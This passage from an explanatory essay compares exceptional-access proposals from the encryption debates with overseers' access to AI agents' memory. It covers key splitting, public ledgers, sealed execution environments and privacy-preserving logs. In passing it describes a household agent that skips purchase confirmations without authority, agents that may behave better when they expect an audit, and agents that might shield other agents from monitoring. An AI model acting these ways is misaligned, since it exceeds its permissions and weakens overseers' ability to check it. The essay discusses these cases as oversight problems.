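The group narrowed the problem further, to phones that the police have seized and whose spare key is stored inside the phone. A thief would have to get hold of each phone, because there is no central store of keys to break into. The group also set aside special software updates as a means of access, since people who suspected that updates came from the police might stop installing them. It did not make a priority of data in the cloud, where providers often already have the keys.

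It then listed eight principles that any proposal for phones should meet:

- **Utility:** it solves a problem that police have shown they have.
- **Equity:** it does not make existing inequalities in policing worse.
- **Specificity:** the means of opening one phone is useless for opening another.
- **Focus:** it does not noticeably reduce security for everyone else.
- **Authorisation:** police can use it only after a legal process, such as getting a warrant.
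- **Limitation:** the law restricts it by, for example, the seriousness of the crime.
- **Auditability:** each use leaves a record, and the phone's owner eventually learns of it.
- **Oversight:** the public and policymakers get regular reports on its use.

The group partly based these on a design by the computer scientist Stefan Savage. In his *Lawful Device Access without Mass Surveillance Risk* (2018), the phone saves a copy of its owner's passcode in a component that ordinary software can write to but not read. Investigators with a court order would have to keep the phone for a long time before they could recover the passcode. The phone's encryption stays the same. Police could do this with a few hundred phones, but they could hardly seize a whole population's phones without anyone noticing.

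In *Judge, Jury & Encryptioner*, Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler (2019) object that Savage's design still relies on manufacturers to restrain the government and does not guarantee that the public will learn about each use. In *SELDOM*, Wagner, Matzutt and Henze (2026) put its waiting period at hours to days and expect slow adoption because people would need phones with special hardware. Requiring physical possession of the phone also gives little protection against someone who can easily get hold of it, such as a border officer or an angry spouse. The Carnegie group wanted to test proposals against both cases. It did not conclude that any existing design was viable, and its members disagreed about whether the law should require one.

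### Making each use expensive

Mass surveillance also becomes difficult if each use of the access mechanism is expensive. In 2018 the computer scientists Charles Wright and Mayank Varia proposed attaching a mathematical puzzle to each message. Anyone who solves the puzzle can recover the message's key, so nobody has to store keys that could be stolen or given up for a bribe. Solving it takes a great deal of computing power, and the solver must first pay for a large preliminary calculation. Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler report that the designers could set the price anywhere from $1,000 to $1 million per message. At $1,000, reading 100 messages from one suspect would cost $100,000, and reading a million messages would cost $1 billion.

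However, a price limits how much someone can read without restricting who can read. Wagner and colleagues object that anyone with enough computing power can solve the puzzles, and that doing so leaves no public record. A foreign intelligence service could pay more easily than a small police force. The protection also weakens with time. If the cost of computing halved every two years, a puzzle that costs $1,000 to solve today would cost about $31 in ten years, so someone who had saved the encrypted message could wait for the price to fall.

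An older idea was to limit access by chance instead of cost. In the 1990s the cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Ronald Rivest described "translucent" encryption, which would let police open each message with a fixed probability. If that probability were 2%, police would have an 87% chance of opening at least one message in a conversation of 100, but would open only two on average. They could look into most people's conversations and still lack the evidence they needed about a real suspect.

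*A Roadmap for Exceptional Access Research* (Varia, 2018) set out a research agenda on the subject. Susan Landau, another member of the *Keys under doormats* group, replied in Lawfare that Varia had not dealt with the underlying security risks. The costly design supports both arguments. It removes the central store of keys that worried the sceptics, but only by giving every message a weakness that anyone rich enough can exploit.

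### Splitting a key among five holders

Clipper's designers split each key in two, and investigators needed both parts. In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a more flexible method, which can divide a key among five holders so that any three can rebuild it. For the household agent's memory, the five holders might be a court, a regulator, a university, a civil liberties group and the provider.

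The method hides the key in a curve. Here the key is 7, and each holder gets the height of the curve at one point:

```
curve     y = 7 + x + x²       (the key is the height at x = 0)

holder    1     2     3     4     5
share     9    13    19    27    37
```

Three points determine a curve of this type, so holders 1, 2 and 3 can recover the key by calculating 3 × 9 − 3 × 13 + 19 = 7. Holders 1 and 2 can't recover it alone, because their shares, 9 and 13, also fit the curve y = 3 + 7x − x², which would make the key 3. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which two shares reveal nothing about the key.

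The arrangement still works if two holders lose their shares or refuse to cooperate, and a thief needs three shares. If each holder had an independent 5% chance of being robbed in a given year, the chance of a thief obtaining three or more shares that year would be about 0.12%, compared with 5% for a key kept in one place.

The chances may not be independent, though. One flaw could expose all five holders if they use the same software, and one government may be able to pressure all of them. Three holders could also secretly agree to read someone's data, or a convincing forged court order could fool three honest ones. Once the holders have rebuilt the key, anyone who sees it can copy it and use it without them from then on. Some systems avoid this by letting the holders decrypt a particular item together without assembling the key, but whoever receives the readable text can still copy it.

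### Strangers and consortiums

Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler wanted to involve people whom no government could choose in advance. In their design, each phone secretly picks other phones at random as its helpers. To open a seized phone, police first need approval from "custodians", such as courts, watchdogs and universities, which can reveal the helpers but cannot open the phone. Officers must then find enough of the helper phones in person and get a digital signature from each, which does not expose the private data on it.

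A foreign spy who stole the custodians' keys would still have to track down strangers around the country. The design also imposes what Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler call a "social cost", because a government that opened thousands of phones would have to involve many thousands of citizens, who would talk about it.

The designers don't expect police to prefer this mechanism to a simpler backdoor, and the search for helpers could take too long in an emergency. The design also needs secure processors, a manufacturer that does not sabotage the mechanism and at least one honest custodian. The designers accept that it may not work under a totalitarian government, which may have no independent institutions to act as custodians.

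Wagner and colleagues apply shared control to a smaller piece of information, a user's internet address. Their system, Seldom, is based on Tor, a network that hides who is visiting a website by passing traffic through several computers. Seldom also stores each user's address in encrypted form, and only a consortium of independent organisations, acting together, can decrypt it. Police who see suspicious traffic have to justify their request for the address to the consortium. A log that nobody can alter records the request and the decision, and the public can read the details after a delay so that suspects aren't warned. A successful request reveals only who the user was, not what an encrypted connection contained.

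In tests, Seldom was almost as fast as Tor. Its main drawback was storage, since keeping two years of encrypted identities for a network of Tor's size would take up to 636 terabytes. The system relies on the consortium as a whole being honest, and the operators of its database can see information about every outgoing connection, though not who made it. Users who notice a pattern of abuse in the log can leave for another network, and suspects can do the same before police investigate them. If a law required every network to work like Seldom, users could no longer protect themselves by leaving.

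### Access that leaves a public trace

These designs mostly try to make abuse difficult, while *Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems* (Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer, 2021) concentrates on making it visible. With ordinary key escrow, someone who steals a decryption key can use it for years without leaving any sign. Adding auditors who share control of the keys doesn't solve this if they collude or someone secretly copies the keys. The paper also rejects high costs and lotteries, since investigators are unlikely to accept barriers that obstruct legitimate cases.

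They call a system abuse-resistant if it has three features. It enforces limits that everyone agreed on in advance, such as the number of people under surveillance. Any unauthorised use of the access keys leaves evidence that the public or an auditor can detect. Honest investigators with a warrant can read the messages it covers. Such a system can still be abused, but people can discover the abuse quickly and restore security by issuing new keys. Kaptchuk, in *Abuse-Resistant Government Backdoors*, adds that mathematics should enforce the limits, because the people most likely to abuse a system are those who ignore the law.

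The design depends on a public ledger, a record that anyone can read and nobody can secretly change. The ledger contains no keys, so breaking into it would not help a thief decrypt anything. For a warrant w and a message with known details such as its sender and recipient, the system uses three functions:

```
p(w) = 1             the warrant obeys the agreed limits
t(w)                 the facts about the warrant that the public may see
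θ(w, details) = 1    the warrant covers this message
```

Police first ask a judge to approve the warrant. Before they can read the messages it covers, they must activate it by publishing t(w) on the ledger, with a proof that the warrant is within the limits. The public entry doesn't have to name the suspect. For example, it might show only that police activated a warrant on a certain day and that it covers one person.

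#### Access arranged beforehand

If police activate the warrant before a message is sent, the scheme works much like a traditional wiretap. The sender's app first fetches the latest ledger entry, which contains the encrypted active warrants. It then encrypts the message twice, once for the recipient and once for the police. When the police process their copy, they get the message if a warrant covers it and a zero if none does. The sender's app can't detect which result they will get, so it can't warn a suspect. A mathematical proof attached to the message shows that both copies have the same content without revealing that content.

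Green and colleagues prove that this design is secure if several existing cryptographic tools are secure. The result holds even if the police and the judge are both corrupt. They could still approve an unjustified warrant, but it would have to respect the agreed limits, and using it would leave an entry on the ledger. The drawback is that every user's app must keep in regular contact with the access system.

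#### Access to past data

Police often want messages from before a crime, when they had no suspect and no warrant. The sender's app can't tie a message to a warrant that doesn't exist yet. A request for what the household agent remembered last month would run into the same problem. A master key would solve it, but someone could steal the key and use it without being detected.

The alternative is to lock each message so that proof of a properly published warrant opens it. This requires extractable witness encryption, which locks a message with a claim instead of a key, so that only someone who has evidence for the claim can open it. Here the evidence would be a signed warrant that obeys the limits and covers the message, plus proof that the required facts are on the ledger.

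Green and colleagues prove that their system for past data would work if extractable witness encryption existed for the claim in question. They also prove that building any abuse-resistant system for past data would mean building extractable witness encryption for a closely related claim, so a cleverer design can't avoid the need for it.

The second proof rests on what would happen if corrupt police and a corrupt judge could produce the necessary evidence in private. They could then read messages without publishing anything, and the system would not be abuse-resistant. So in any system that meets the definition, the evidence must be impossible to fake in private and must also be what unlocks the message. Encryption with those two properties is extractable witness encryption.

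Safe access to past data may still be possible. Cryptographers consider a version that works for every kind of claim implausible, but one for a particular, simple claim might exist. Known techniques might be enough if a single organisation ran a simple ledger, but that organisation could then bypass the public record. Green and colleagues concluded in 2021 that a system offering meaningful security was impractical with the techniques then known.

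Green and colleagues' result seems to conflict with the Carnegie group's, which found stored data more promising than messages in transit. The results differ because the two groups were willing to trust different things. The Carnegie group relied on the fact that police must physically have a phone to open it, and its owner will usually notice. Green and colleagues assumed no trusted hardware, so they had no physical substitute for an honest keyholder. To provide access to past data on a distant server, a designer has to trust either an institution or some hardware, and should say which.

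Green and colleagues don't recommend using their system, and they note that determined criminals could turn to other software. Someone would also have to decide what limits the system enforces and how much the public sees. The system would not block a warrant for an entire city if those limits allowed it.

### Would a secure mechanism be enough?

Research on such systems continues, and somebody may eventually solve the security problem. *Security Is Not Enough* (Monteiro, 2026) argues that opponents who have treated privacy purely as a matter of security would then have few arguments left. Many of them would probably still object, though. When Apple proposed software, later dropped, that would search users' own devices for images of child sexual abuse, long-standing critics of exceptional access raised objections that went beyond security.

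Monteiro doesn't say what a fuller idea of privacy would contain, but contextual integrity is one possible answer. Even if information about Ines's appointment is sent to an investigator securely, it still reaches someone she never meant to tell. A secure design would remove one strong reason to refuse access, but the investigator would still need a good reason to read the agent's memory.

The mechanisms differ most in what would happen after something goes wrong. In the comparison below, a mechanism is "targeted" if each use opens no more than one person's data, "detectable" if people outside the police can find out when it is used, and "revocable" if someone can cancel stolen means of access.

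| Mechanism | Targeted | Detectable | Slow to scale | Revocable | Tested in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One master key, split three of five | No | Only if a holder reports it | Not after someone copies the key | Only for data encrypted later | For company secrets, not police access |
| Silent participant (Levy and Robinson) | Yes | Not by the people in the chat | Partly: an employee handles each request | Probably, for later messages | In telephone exchanges only |
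| Long seizure of a phone (Savage) | Yes | Usually: the owner loses the phone | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Costly puzzles (Wright and Varia) | Yes, one message at a time | No | Yes, until computing gets cheaper | No: anyone who can pay can use them | No |
| Random helper phones (Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Consortium (Wagner and colleagues) | Yes, and reveals only an identity | Yes, after a delay | Partly: the consortium reviews each request | Yes | Prototype only |
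| Public ledger, access arranged beforehand (Green and colleagues) | If the agreed limits require it | Yes | If the agreed limits require it | Yes, by issuing new keys | No |
| Public ledger, access to past data (Green and colleagues) | If the agreed limits require it | Yes, in theory | If the agreed limits require it | Yes, in theory | No: the encryption it needs may not exist |

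## How far does the comparison with phones and messages hold?

In the encryption disputes, governments mostly wanted to read something that a person had locked. An overseer who wants to know why the household agent skipped a confirmation is investigating a program, whose memory usually isn't locked. Some lessons from those disputes still apply, but others depend on features of police work that may not be present when an overseer inspects an agent.

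Abelson and colleagues use the term "exceptional access" for access outside the intended bounds of the original transaction, so it can apply to unencrypted data too. A stranger who reads about Ines's appointment is outside those bounds even if nobody ever encrypted the file. If she had chosen the agent knowing that an inspector would check its memory every month, the inspector's reading would be within them.

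### Where the lessons carry over

Anyone with standing power to read the memories of many people's agents is worth attacking, whether or not the memories are encrypted. Abelson and colleagues warned about this risk for readable data too. Police had asked social networks for rapid, automated access to data the networks could already read, and the group considered such access a vulnerability. They also cited the Office of Personnel Management, which held sensitive data for many US federal agencies, so an attack on that one office exposed data from all of them. Likewise, if an inspectorate could read agents' memories at several providers, an attack on it could expose memories from all of them.

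People can also use access meant for safety checks for other purposes. DeChant expects three kinds of misuse: someone using a household robot's memories to spy on the rest of the family, a company mining the agents it rents out for commercial information, and a government looking for forbidden political organising. Keeping memory readable so that overseers can check agents for safety makes all three easier.

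Memory can become a way around encryption. Suppose Walter had told Ines about his job in an encrypted message and her agent had made a note of it. Police who couldn't get the message from the messaging company could ask the agent's provider for the note. In *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption* (2025), the cryptographer Matthew Green connects AI assistants with European proposals to make companies scan private messages, and wonders whether end-to-end encrypted privacy has a future. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) recommends processing encrypted messages on the user's own device where possible and keeping AI features off until people turn them on. It adds that group consent is difficult, because one person's choice exposes what others wrote. The comparison with messages is exact for notes like the one about Walter, because the agent has copied the message.

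### Whether to seal what is already open

Clipper's opponents were defending encryption that people already had or could soon buy. Providers, however, can usually read an agent's memory today, so the choice is often whether to take that ability away. This gives overseers a good argument, because they are asking to keep an existing check, much as the British government says of Apple's backups, and nobody has to build a risky new mechanism.

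But the security argument also applies to access that overseers already have. If a large store of readable memories attracts thieves, existing stores already do, and sealing them would remove a target. The history of encryption therefore gives providers a reason to seal memory, and overseers who want to keep their access need a better justification than already having it.

An agent's memory is also harder to keep private than a message, because the model has to read the memory. Tech Policy Press' *Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages* concludes that even a trusted execution environment offers weaker guarantees than end-to-end encryption.

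Still, such an environment can keep the provider's staff out. On 13 May 2026 Meta announced Incognito Chat, which lets people talk to its AI in WhatsApp and uses such an environment to stop Meta from reading the conversation. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (Christakis and colleagues, 2026) calls it the closest functional equivalent to end-to-end encryption for a service that needs a company's servers. The chat disappears when the user leaves it, so this version has no persistent memory to inspect. The paper leaves open whether Meta could add memory that stays inside the environment.

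A provider that can't read conversations can't use human moderators in the usual way. Automatic filters can still refuse a request inside the sealed environment, but Meta doesn't see the refusals. Christakis and colleagues add that lawsuits against chatbot companies often depend on what the company knew or should have known, and a company that can't read a conversation doesn't know what is in it. A provider could therefore want to seal memory for a reason that has little to do with its users' privacy.

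How much sealing matters also depends on what people were promised. A separate chatbot app has made no commitment to end-to-end encryption, so its provider is free to choose whether to offer it. WhatsApp has already told its users that the company can't read their messages, and Christakis and colleagues argue that an assistant inside the app weakens that protection if it sends readable text to the company's servers. Users may not notice the change. Giving an overseer access to that assistant's memory would be much closer to breaking a seal than giving access to the memory of a separate app.

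### Checking an agent or investigating a person

Police who search a phone want to know what a particular person did, and they usually can't warn that person first. A safety overseer often wants to know only whether an agent has learned something dangerous. The overseer may not need the user's name, and can tell the user about the inspection beforehand.

That last difference matters for security, because people who know about the access can notice misuse. An inspector could send Ines a record of every entry opened. The overseer might still want to hide the timing of inspections from the agent, in case it behaves better when it expects an audit.

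Inspectors can also usually wait for access. For a monthly check of the household agent, the key could stay in a bank's safe deposit box, where Abelson and colleagues suggested that businesses keep their backup keys. After an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, investigators would want access sooner.

Unlike police investigating a suspect, an evaluator can copy an agent, fill the copy's memory with invented entries and watch it shop a hundred times. Overseers therefore need a stronger reason than police do to open a real person's memory store, at least when an artificial one would answer the question.

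An agent can't be examined separately from its user when the user caused the problem. If Rob had taught the agent to hide purchases from Ines, explaining its behaviour would mean investigating Rob. A provider looking for fraud has the same difficulty, since warning the user would help the fraudster. Inspecting the agent's memory in these cases is in effect a search of a person, and it should require specific grounds and independent approval, as a search does.

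Inspection may also be far more common than wiretapping. American courts reported about 3,200 wiretaps in 2019. If a provider had ten million household agents and someone read the memory of one in a hundred each year, that would be 100,000 readings, about 31 times the number of wiretaps. Open, routine inspection has some advantages, because staff get practice and outsiders can test the system. But most of the people affected would have done nothing to attract attention, and no judge would have considered their cases.

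### Why employers may keep the keys

In October 2017 Rod Rosenstein, then the US deputy attorney general, argued that companies already build access into encrypted systems without anyone objecting. FCW's *DOJ rebrands encryption pitch* (2017) quotes his examples, which include managing security keys centrally and recovering a laptop when its user forgets the password. "No one calls any of those functions a 'backdoor'," he said.

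He was right that such access is common at work. Clark, van Oorschot and colleagues (2018), in *Securing Email*, report that companies using encrypted email often keep access to their employees' private keys. They do this to comply with regulations, scan for spam and malware, detect fraud or insider trading, and avoid losing old messages. *Descriptions of Key Escrow Systems* includes an early example, a Bankers Trust product in which employees registered their keys with escrow agents their company had chosen.

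In *A Response to “Responsible Encryption”*, Pfefferkorn (2017) replied to Rosenstein by asking to whom encryption should be responsible. Clipper served the government rather than the people who would use it to protect their calls. At work, whoever recovers the key often owns the data and would suffer from losing it. FIPR's *Key recovery* describes this as the original business case, because a company needs its own files even if something happens to an employee's key.

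Abelson and colleagues compared recovering an encryption key at work to replacing a lost office key. Only a few people can do it, and they often work in the same place and may know the employee, who is often the one who asked for help. Business rules about access are usually well known, and audits guard against fraud and mistakes.

This description is a little too favorable. An employer may be reading messages to catch insider trading, not to help a worker recover a file, and the only notice may be a line in a staff handbook. *Securing Email* also warns that anyone who keeps such keys can expose messages through incompetence, a disloyal employee or a subpoena. Many workers accept the arrangement because they need the job. The European Court of Human Rights set some limits in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* in 2017, after a company read an engineer's messages to his brother and fiancée on an account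 he had opened for work. The court found that Romania's courts had failed to protect his privacy, partly because they hadn't established whether the company had told him beforehand how far the monitoring would go.

Workplace escrow is acceptable when everyone knows who owns the data, access is limited to work, and the employee has real notice. Employees can also keep private matters off the company's system.

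Signature keys, which let their holder approve a contract or payment in someone's name, should stay out of escrow even where other keys are held in escrow. Abelson and colleagues found no legitimate reason to recover a signature key, since its owner can cancel it and get another. If someone else held a copy, nobody could prove who had signed. Similarly, an overseer may need to read an agent's records but shouldn't be able to write new entries or act as the user. If the overseer could add a line about skipping confirmations, finding that line would prove very little about the agent.

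### A coding agent and a companion

A company's coding agent meets the conditions fairly well. Its memory might record how to run the tests or which files to leave alone. The company owns the code, is responsible for the result and can tell its programmers that it reads the notes. The company also needs the notes if a programmer leaves. The main danger is that the agent saves something personal, for instance that a colleague is away on Thursdays for medical treatment. The company's right to inspect its code doesn't extend to that, so the agent shouldn't store it.

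A personal companion meets almost none of these conditions. The user isn't working for anyone, the conversations have no agreed limits, and the user may tell the companion things they would never put in a work email. Replika, the companion in the audit by Jarin and colleagues, stored many personal details that nobody had asked it to remember. The provider runs the service, but it doesn't own what a user says about their grief or marriage in the way that an employer owns a sales file. A user might still want a spare key in case they lose their own, but they could leave it with a friend, which would allow recovery without giving an overseer access.

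The household agent is in between. It pays bills, which someone may have to account for, but its memory also contains notes about Ines's heart. Rob operates the agent, as the company operates the coding agent, but he isn't Ines's employer, and paying for the software doesn't entitle him to read her medical notes.

### Does the agent have a privacy claim of its own?

So far we have considered only people's privacy. Some philosophers argue that monitoring could also wrong the AI system. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) makes this argument about systems that, on our evidence, have a non-negligible chance of having moral interests of their own.

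Bradley and Saad imagine Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain, whose makers constantly monitor what she does and thinks. The makers usually hide this from her to see how she behaves when she believes nobody is watching, so she hasn't consented. They might later shape her mind until she would agree, but Bradley and Saad reject consent that rests on earlier deception and brainwashing. They think the monitoring probably wrongs her, much as an extreme totalitarian state would harm its citizens by constantly watching what they do and think. They extend their concerns to capable successors of today's language models, but allow that developers might find an ethical way to align such systems.

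*Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) holds that moral consideration for AI systems is compatible with safe oversight, interruption and correction. It recommends making edits reversible and recording what researchers do with each version of a system. It also warns against giving systems an incentive to display distress. It doesn't treat a system's strong refusal to be deleted as proof of welfare. Kyle Fish, who works on model welfare at Anthropic, told 80,000 Hours that safety and welfare aren't fundamentally in tension.

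*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes surveillance as both a possible welfare harm and a standard oversight tool. An agent that cared about other agents' welfare might therefore want to shield them from monitoring. Researchers haven't established that this happens in current models.

Bradley and Saad's example of Emma involves constant, secret monitoring of thought. Even if they are right about her, the example is a much weaker reason to object to opening one memory file after an unconfirmed order.

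### The household agent's six entries

The lessons from encryption apply to some of the household agent's entries much more than to others:

| Entry | How far the lessons apply | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The appointment | Fully | It is private health information, and Ines shared it only so that the agent could plan |
| The secret | Fully | Walter never agreed to any of this, and no overseer needs it to check the agent |
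| The login | Fully | It gives the power to act as the user, so nobody should hold a spare copy for oversight |
| The grocery rule | Partly | Someone checking an order may need it, but a search across many homes could reveal people's religion |
| The boiler job | Partly | An overseer may need to check the permission to spend, but the date and budget would help a fraudster |
| The shortcut | Hardly at all | The agent wrote it, it reveals almost nothing about anyone, and it bears directly on safety |

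This only helps if an overseer can get one entry without the others. If the entries share a single file, as they would in OpenClaw, the whole file needs as much protection as its most private entry.

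## Can memory be checked without opening it to people?

A program could read the whole file and report only the shortcut, so no person learns about Ines's heart or Walter's job. If the program ran inside a trusted execution environment, even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to see what it read. Several companies already use such environments to keep their own staff from reading users' chats, and an overseer could run checks there too. But a company that can't read the memory in its own service can't look for problems in it either.

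### One request to a sealed service

Suppose the household agent runs on a sealed service, one whose provider has set up its computers to prevent itself from reading users' data. Ines asks when her next appointment is. The first three steps below follow a prototype that Biderman, Narayan and Ré describe in *Mind the Trust Gap*. The fourth follows Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs a sealed chat service.

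1. Ines's phone creates a temporary key for this session. It also has a lasting key for her stored data.
2. The phone asks the server for a remote attestation, a signed proof from the hardware of which software it is running. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the software as it loads and signs it, using a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. If the fingerprint is not the one the phone expects, the phone sends nothing.
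3. The phone encrypts the question so that only the isolated environment can decrypt it. Inside, the model works on plaintext as usual, and the environment encrypts the answer before it leaves.
4. The environment encrypts the conversation, along with any data derived from it, and writes the result to ordinary storage outside. Then it discards the key. To use the stored data again, it needs the key from Ines's phone.

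The protection adds little delay. In the prototype, attestation took two to six seconds at the start of each chat. After that, sealing slowed a small model by 22% but a 32-billion-parameter model by only 0.3%, because the larger model spends most of its time on its own calculations.

### Confer, WhatsApp and Apple

Confer is a sealed chatbot from Moxie Marlinspike, who founded the messaging app Signal. According to heise online's *Confer*, users register with a passkey, which they can protect with a fingerprint, their face or a device PIN. Their device derives the encryption keys from the passkey and never shares those keys with Confer. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *What if your chatbot was end-to-end encrypted?* says that people with the right skills can check that the server runs the published source code, but that passkeys can be hard to synchronise between devices. A household that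 shared an agent would have to synchronise its passkey reliably, since losing the key would presumably mean losing the memory.

In March 2026 Marlinspike announced that Confer's technology would also underpin Meta AI, while Confer stayed independent. In the announcement, which Muffett quotes in *Moxie Marlinspike, of Signal fame, announces partnership with Meta*, Marlinspike compared the plan to the work that gave billions of people end-to-end encryption by default. Meta announced Incognito Chat two months later. It is unclear how much of it comes from Confer, because *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* describes it as an extension of Private Processing, which Meta already used to summarise WhatsApp messages.

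WhatsApp's system is also designed to hide who sent a request. The phone sends its encrypted request through another company, Fastly, which can see who the user is but not what the request contains. Meta's gateway receives the request without the user's identity. This works only if the two companies don't combine what they know.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, handles requests too demanding for the user's device. According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk (2026), Apple publishes every production version of the server software in a public log, so outsiders can examine the software that users' devices will connect to.

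Apple's system and Incognito Chat both erase the data after each request. This protects privacy, but it wouldn't work for a household agent, which has to remember details about the boiler from one request to the next. Tinfoil's design suggests that a sealed service can have persistent memory, because it builds a search index of old chats inside the sealed environment and stores it encrypted.

### What the seal depends on

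In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier explains that these environments separate the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it. Ines has to trust the chip's manufacturer, the software inside the environment and whoever examined that software, rather than the provider's promise not to read her memory.

Attestation proves which program is running, but not that the program is trustworthy. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) points out that the attested code could guarantee that the service keeps all of a user's data. Someone has to read the code to check, and few users can. Data is also protected only while it stays inside the sealed environment. If someone runs OpenClaw in a sealed part of Amazon's cloud but uses Claude as its model, Anthropic still receives the prompts.

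An attestation can also cover less than customers assume. In *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, Bednar checked one service and found that its attestation did not cover the model's weights or the software that runs the model. A safety overseer would want to know which model is making the decisions. heise online could not find out which model Confer used at launch.

Experts have examined WhatsApp's system more closely than most. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues, eight of which could have let an attacker bypass the privacy guarantees. Before launch, Meta fully fixed 16 issues, partly fixed four, and chose not to fix eight minor ones. Trail of Bits concluded that trusted execution environments (TEEs) can support private AI features, but only if developers get hundreds of details right,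 and it expects other companies to make similar mistakes. An overseer should ask for an audit of this kind before accepting a claim that memory is "sealed".

### EFF's objection

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) is less convinced. In September 2026, Portnoy and Klosowski argued in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* that AI features blur the assumption behind secure messaging that only the people in a conversation can read it. They are less concerned about features that run entirely on the phone, but some features need more computing power than a phone has. Companies present trusted execution environments (TEEs) as the answer for those features. As the title indicates, they don't think TEEs resolve the conflict.

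In *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, dkg argues that the security of sealed cloud computing is doubtful, especially against a company as powerful as Meta. The sealed environment is in Meta's own data centre, and Trail of Bits notes that AMD's chips do not fully protect against advanced physical attacks.

Neither Meta nor Confer seems to have answered EFF's article directly. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* probably gives the best available reply. It accepts that the protection is weaker than end-to-end encryption and compares it with an ordinary chatbot, whose provider can read everything. That is the right comparison for most of the household agent's entries, because the provider could read them before. But a message that Walter sent Ines through an encrypted app should be judged by EFF's comparison with end-to-end encryption, since a sealed agent adds a place where his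 words are readable.

EFF also wants people to be able to keep some of their data away from AI altogether. In October 2026, Apple added a setting that lets users exclude apps from Siri AI. In *Victory! You Can Now Exclude Apps from Siri AI*, Klosowski (2026) welcomed the setting as one of EFF's requests. It also leaves less for anyone to inspect, because an agent can't remember data it never sees.

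### What the provider can no longer check

With Incognito Chat, Meta can't pass suspicious conversations to reviewers, alert the police to a threat, or look for misuse that shows up only over weeks.

Meta has described some of the safeguards that replace these checks. The model is trained to refuse certain requests, and separate classifiers inside the environment scan for harmful content, unsafe code and help with cyberattacks. The software can temporarily block someone who repeatedly tries to get around the limits, and it can direct a person who mentions suicide to expert help. People at Meta see an exchange only if the user sends it to them in a report.

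*The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* lists what these classifiers are likely to miss, including ambiguous requests, fiction that hides a real intention, and harm that builds up over many messages. Ordinary services miss such things too, but their staff can study the failures afterwards. The paper therefore predicts that accountability will move to the design stage, when the provider decides what its classifiers should block. An outside evaluator could test those decisions with invented conversations, but user reports would be the only evidence of how often the classifiers fail real users.

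Confer appears to have published no comparable account, but Marlinspike's earlier views offer a hint. Platformer's *The battle inside Signal* reports that he thought the app needed no robust content policy because its employees could not see the content. That makes some sense for a messaging app, where people write all the messages, but less for an AI service, whose own model writes half the conversation, and still less for an agent that can spend money.

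### Leaving the check to the user

A check by the user exposes the least. Mistral AI's *What is the Memories feature?* tells users they can view, add, edit or delete memories at any time, and the larger providers offer something similar. Ines can also catch errors that no outsider could, because she knows whether early starts are bad for her. But in the audit by Jarin and colleagues, the memory pages showed less than half of what the products had stored. Ines would also have to recognise the shortcut as a problem, and looking through the whole list would show her Rob's entries too.

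Software can do some of the watching for her. Zheng, Chen and Hu (2025), in *AudAgent*, present a tool that runs on the user's machine and compares what an agent does with what its privacy policy allows. First, several language models read the policy separately and vote on its meaning. The result is a list that gives, for each type of data:

- when the company may collect it
- what it may use the data for
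- who else may receive it
- how long the company may keep it

While the agent works, a small program on the same machine looks for sensitive data in everything that passes between the user, the agent and outside services. It compares each transfer with a list, shows possible violations in a browser window and can block a transfer. Only the user sees the results.

Using AudAgent, Zheng and colleagues found that many privacy policies have no explicit safeguards for highly sensitive data such as US social security numbers. Many agents, including ones that used Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models, did not refuse to pass such numbers to outside tools. A check against the policies alone would have missed these transfers, because the policies didn't forbid them. AudAgent blocks them anyway.

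The tool assumes that the software directing the agent runs on the user's device, as OpenClaw does. It can't track what happens to data after a provider receives it, so it can't confirm that a company deletes a chat after 30 days. It also checks for privacy violations, not unsafe habits. It might stop the agent from sending the pharmacy password to a stranger, but it would have no reason to flag "Repeat orders go through faster without the confirmation step".

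### Logs without the contents

An activity log records what an agent did. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan suggests that logs of memory and reasoning could help explain why an agent failed at a long task. Chan also suggests that people may recognise some harm only long after it happened, and warns that whoever collects the logs could use them for surveillance. One remedy is to record less detail. For example, a log could show that an agent used a certain tool but not what it sent.

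The same idea works for memory if the log includes provenance. An evaluator might see only this about the household agent:

```
entry 5   written 9 Feb     source: agent's own inference
entry 5   retrieved 2 Mar   next action: purchase, not confirmed
entry 5   retrieved 16 Mar  next action: purchase, not confirmed
```

These three lines contain nothing about anyone's health, but they give the evaluator a good reason to ask for entry 5 and no reason to ask for the others. Proving that the entry caused the purchases would still require rerunning the agent without it.

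Even a log without contents can reveal private information. If the agent retrieves an entry and then books a taxi to the same place every few weeks, the pattern could suggest medical treatment. The log is also only as reliable as the system that writes it. Chan expects visibility to be much harder when people run agents themselves. A bank could require proof that an agent's software keeps a log before dealing with the agent, but that would give the bank power over which agents people may use.

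### Statistics about many agents

A provider can learn how many agents have picked up the same shortcut without knowing which households they belong to. Anthropic built a system called Clio to answer such questions about conversations, and Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described it in December 2024. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Clio groups similar summaries, and a model writes a description of each group. Clio drops groups with too few users and checks the remaining descriptions for private information. Analysts can browse the descriptions without opening the conversations.

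Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy in a test on roughly 20,000 invented chats whose topics the researchers already knew. It also revealed a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. For safety work, a small number of authorised employees can trace a group of conversations back to individual accounts. This makes Clio more useful to an overseer, but the privacy of those users then depends on Anthropic's internal rules.

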